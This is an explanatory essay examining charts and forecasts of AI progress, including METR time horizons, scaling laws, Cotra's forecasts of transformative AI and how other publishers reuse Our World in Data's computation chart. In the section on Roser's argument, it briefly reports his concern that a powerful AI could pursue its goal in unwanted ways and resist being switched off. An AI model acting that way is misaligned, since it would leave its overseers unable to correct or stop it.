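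Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR largely concedes the first point, describing its tasks as much cleaner than real work. On the second, its contractors are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, mostly graduates of leading universities, so they are competent but hardly typical. They also start each task without any background, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

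Equal multiples on the chart may not represent equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the Data Insight's rise from 10 seconds to 20 minutes falls in the 2-to-30-minute range.

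### How the projection has fared

Both of the Data Insight's figures are 80% horizons. Headlines about METR usually quote 50% horizons, which are several times longer:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
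| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

The last row gives METR's first estimates for that model, using the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. In the ten months between o3 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months and the 80% horizon about every six. The two had previously risen together. Readers of the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed the change, and one suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

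The measurements were very noisy. After METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those take people. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

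METR published a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

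If the one-week horizon is a 50% figure, as METR's headline numbers usually are, it should be compared with o3's 92 minutes, which makes the increase about 26-fold in under two years. Comparing it with the Data Insight's 20 minutes, an 80% figure, would overstate the increase as 120-fold. The ratios in the table for o3 and Opus 4.6 would put the newest models' 80% horizon between three and nine hours.

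That is ahead of the trend METR had published when the Data Insight came out. Doubling every seven months from 20 minutes would have reached about two hours by autumn 2026, and two eight-hour working days only in mid-2028. The projection of "days" within a few years therefore looks sound and perhaps cautious, but AI probably can't yet complete tasks that long with 80% reliability.

### Test scores and real work

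*Dynabench* warned in 2021 that models with superhuman test scores "falter in real-world scenarios". The Data Insight also notes that it is unclear how far the results generalise. METR cautions that its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. Its researchers found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work rather than relying on automatic checks.

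METR tested this directly for the November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results, met the standard it expects of employees.

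Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. Naam estimates that the best models had a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's index, not a METR measurement. With an 80% horizon of three to nine hours, the gap with OpenAI's figure would be 15- to 45-fold. Naam's comparison of matching models gives 33-fold, which is in that range and a better guide than the 133. The 80% threshold is also harsh for real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks people give an AI are impossible or too vague to complete, it can't reach 80% at any task length, however capable it is. Critics raised the problem of impossible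 tasks with Naam, but that alone can't easily explain a gap this large, which also fits what METR and Epoch AI found with their own staff as judges.

In mathematics, by contrast, the rise in test scores has come with a rapid change in what mathematicians do. Mathematical answers are easier to check, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

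## How the charts present AI progress and how others use them

On Our World in Data's topic page, the charts accompany an argument about why AI matters. Giattino and his three co-authors write that AI has immense potential for good but also high risks. They think the expectations of people who work on AI are worth taking seriously, since many experts see a real chance of human-level AI within decades. They object that a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers currently decides how the technology develops, and they want their work to help the wider public take part.

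Roser makes a longer version of this case in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (Our World in Data, 2022), which he wrote alone. He points to harm that has already happened in the Netherlands, where an AI system led to false accusations of benefit fraud against an estimated 26,000 parents. His biggest concern is the alignment problem, the risk that a powerful AI pursues its assigned goal in ways people never wanted, and that they cannot switch it off. He also calls for public funding and cites the researcher Toby Ord's estimate that $10–50 million went to work on alignment in 2020. Companies invested $153 billion in AI that year. Roser describes this as more than 2,000 times the alignment spending, but the ratio is between 3,000 and 15,000.

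The charts of computation and test scores support only part of this argument. They show that AI is advancing quickly, which is a good reason to pay attention, but they can't show how likely the harms are or who should make the decisions.

### Cotra's forecast

In his 2022 history of AI for Our World in Data, Roser goes from the computation chart to a date. He cites Ajeya Cotra, who studied when developers could afford enough computation to match the human brain, on the idea that AI would then match the brain's abilities. Her latest estimate at the time gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2040. The term means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An archived copy from March 2026 still presents this as her latest update, but her views have moved on:

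| Date of forecast | What Cotra was forecasting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | enough computation for transformative AI becomes affordable | 50% by about 2050 |
| 2022 | transformative AI | 50% by 2040 |
| February 2026 | AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task | early 2030s |
| March 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | about 10% by the end of 2026, much likelier within three to five years |

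Cotra gave the February forecast in an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the March one in a post revising her predictions for the year. The dates are for different milestones, so they do not form a single series. But AI that beat every expert at computer-based work would almost certainly be transformative, so she now seems to expect transformative AI at least several years before 2040.

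The blogger Scott Alexander examined what went wrong with Cotra's 2020 forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and how fast "effective computation" would grow. This measure counts better algorithms as extra computation because they let developers do more with the same amount. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6-fold a year. Alexander cites John Crox, whose analysis of Epoch AI's data and projections gave 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which Cotra had expected to become 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200% a year, or a tripling.

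If human-level AI needs 10^12 times as much effective computation as developers had in 2020, reaching it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into a 2023 revision of Cotra's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. The forecast Roser attached to the computation chart therefore went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress, which the chart doesn't show.

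### Does more computation make AI more powerful?

The 2022 picture is subtitled "As training computation has increased, AI systems have become more powerful". Its axes show dates and computation, and the only evidence of ability is in the captions, which describe what selected systems could do.

The capabilities described in the captions, which Chism reproduced, don't consistently increase with computing power. AlphaFold, a major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins, used 100,000 petaFLOP, an eleventh of what Facebook's NEO used to recommend posts. PaLM and Minerva used almost the same amount of computing power, at 2.5 and 2.7 billion petaFLOP, but only Minerva's caption mentions solving college-level mathematics. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical text, so the difference comes mostly from the training data.

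Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train models of similar design with different amounts of computation. Samborska's 2025 article for Our World in Data cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They measured how badly each model predicted the next piece of text and found that, with a good balance between model size and data, the error followed a power law:

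error ∝ (training computation)^(−0.05)

Doubling the computation therefore reduces the error by about 3.4%. A 100-fold increase, which is one gridline on the 2022 picture, reduces it by about a fifth. This is strong evidence that computation improves models, but predicting text is not the same as solving problems. Epoch AI's curves of benchmark scores against computation are closer to what people care about, and they show a clear relationship. But models with more computation also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the curves cannot separate the effect of computation from the effect of better algorithms.

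Growth rates give a rough idea of how much computation and algorithms each contribute. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall 2023), published in *TIME*, reports Epoch AI's 2022 finding that better algorithms were worth a doubling of computation every nine months. If computation doubled every six months, the two together doubled effective computation every 3.6 months, and computation accounted for 60% of the doublings. By Crox's figures, computation's share was about 54%.

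Samborska writes that recent progress has been "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". These shares narrowly support that. Her case is stronger if most algorithmic gains came from many small improvements. But the endnote cites the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, a new design, as support for the claim that much recent progress came from scaling up existing systems.

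She also writes that some abilities, such as three-digit addition, appear abruptly as models grow, and that harmful behaviour might do the same. In an endnote, she adds that some researchers think the suddenness depends on how answers are scored. For example, 728 + 514 has a four-digit answer, so a model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right only 6% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 41% of the time, and at 95% per digit, 81%. Grading whole answers therefore makes steady improvement look sudden. Abrupt changes are still a practical concern, because someone using the model needs the whole answer.

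### Logarithmic and ordinary axes

The choice of axis also affects how fast progress appears. On the logarithmic axis of the 2022 picture, PaLM is at the top and Theseus is at the bottom.

| System | Height on a logarithmic axis | Height on an ordinary axis |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1992) | 10.2 cm | less than the width of an atom |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14.1 cm | 0.00004 mm |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 17.3 cm | 0.15 mm |
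| GPT-3 (2020) | 19.2 cm | 2.5 cm |
| PaLM (2022) | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The chart's logarithmic axis shows the whole history of AI. On a linear axis, the first six decades would be invisible and AI would seem to have begun around 2020. The logarithmic axis also makes explosive growth look steady, but a note on the chart explains the gridlines.

The logarithmic axis is better for comparing growth rates, but it makes large differences in resources look small. GPT-4 would be above PaLM by less than half the distance between gridlines. Yet PaLM cost an estimated $9–23 million to train, according to Roser's endnotes, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put GPT-4's cost at over $100 million. A reader interested in money or electricity would learn more from a linear axis.

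### No natural unit of ability

Computation has a true zero and a fixed unit, so "twice as much computation" has a clear meaning on either axis. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI's ability has no such unit. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

Lewis compares two popular graphs of AI progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same graph with different vertical axes. Each rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to one doubling of its time horizon, so a 30-point gain is about five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

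Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Treating time horizons as a direct measure of ability leads to the odd conclusion that this single upgrade added more ability than the entire history of AI before it. Lewis suggests instead that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in horizon.

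One reasonable reply, which Lewis partly accepts, is that people pay for work by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, while horizons rose from about one hour to five. Lewis thinks economic measures such as revenue and unemployment are the least bad summary of AI's progress, though many other things affect them too.

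The argument weakens claims that ability is growing exponentially or slowing down if those claims rest only on the shape of a curve. It has much less effect on claims about order, such as which of two models is better or when AI passed the human score on a given test.

### Extending the line

Readers who see a long upward line may assume it will continue. Roser wrote in 2022 that there were "no signs that these trends are hitting any limits anytime soon". In an endnote, he added that growth in training computation would eventually fall back to the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Both statements can be true, but readers who skip the endnotes will miss the second. Epoch AI's researchers thought the slowdown was most likely to happen in the early 2030s. Sevilla explained to Henshall that companies will spend more on each model until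 the improvement is no longer worth the cost, and after that only cheaper chips will drive growth.

Predictions of limits to AI progress can also be wrong. Henshall reported in 2023 that Epoch AI's researchers expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2026. Less than two years later, Samborska cited a newer estimate that useful training material could run out within the next few decades.

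For time horizons, even extending the trend line gave too low a forecast. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Cotra considered her January forecast of 24 hours much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Recent models have a reported horizon of about a working week, which is between her two guesses if METR's new tasks are comparable with the old ones.

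Analysts also disagree about whether progress sped up in 2024. Alexander thinks the speedup in the time horizon trend is real and links it to models that do extra computation before answering. Lewis suspects that it comes partly from the tests. METR's original set combined very short tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Steady improvement would then look faster once models reached the longer tasks. Lewis offers a similar explanation for the speedup in Epoch AI's index, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

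### Reuse by other publishers

People who repeat the computation trend sometimes turn it into a claim about ability. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) gives the same two doubling times as Roser's article. It says that AI's computational power used to double every 20 months, and that AI is now "getting twice as powerful every six months". This is roughly correct if "powerful" refers to computation, but most readers will probably take it to mean ability, for which "twice as powerful" has no agreed meaning. Under the 2020 scaling law, doubling the computation makes a language model only 3.4% better at predicting text.

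Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improvements in human life, reposted the Our World in Data text that compares AlexNet with Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The passage has no error ranges and doesn't mention risk, but both were already missing from Our World in Data's wording. On a site about human progress, however, growth in computation looks like good news, whereas the topic page's authors warn that the same growth could bring great benefits or serious harm.

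Notes printed on a picture are more likely to stay with it when people copy it. Phillips Library's *History of AI and Neural Networks* shows the computation picture with the chart of language and image recognition and links to Roser's article, but adds no cautions. Roser's warning that AI can fail in surprising ways outside tests is in an endnote to that article, so students see it only if they follow the link and read to the end.

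Chism, a data scientist at the University of Arizona, rebuilt the picture to practise using a charting tool. He kept the explanation of the logarithmic scale and the note that the estimates should be correct within a factor of two. He added newer systems, with data up to September 2023, but copied the original labels for the doubling times instead of calculating new ones. The factor of two comes from the 2022 study and is too narrow for many recent models, such as GPT-4, whose computation Epoch AI can estimate only to within a factor of about 31.

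Chism's version also omits "billion" from two captions, which list 2.5 petaFLOP for PaLM and 2.7 for Minerva. PaLM's caption therefore gives it less computation than AlexNet, although its dot is far higher on the chart. Someone may also have copied Minerva's figure by mistake into Roser's endnote, which lists 2.7 billion petaFLOP for PaLM.

Henshall's *TIME* article keeps more of the context than any of these. It draws on Epoch AI's research and an interview with Sevilla, and covers data and algorithms as well as computation. It presents the figure for GPT-4's training computation as an estimate and explains why growth should eventually slow. It also reports a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people could misuse AI in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and biology.
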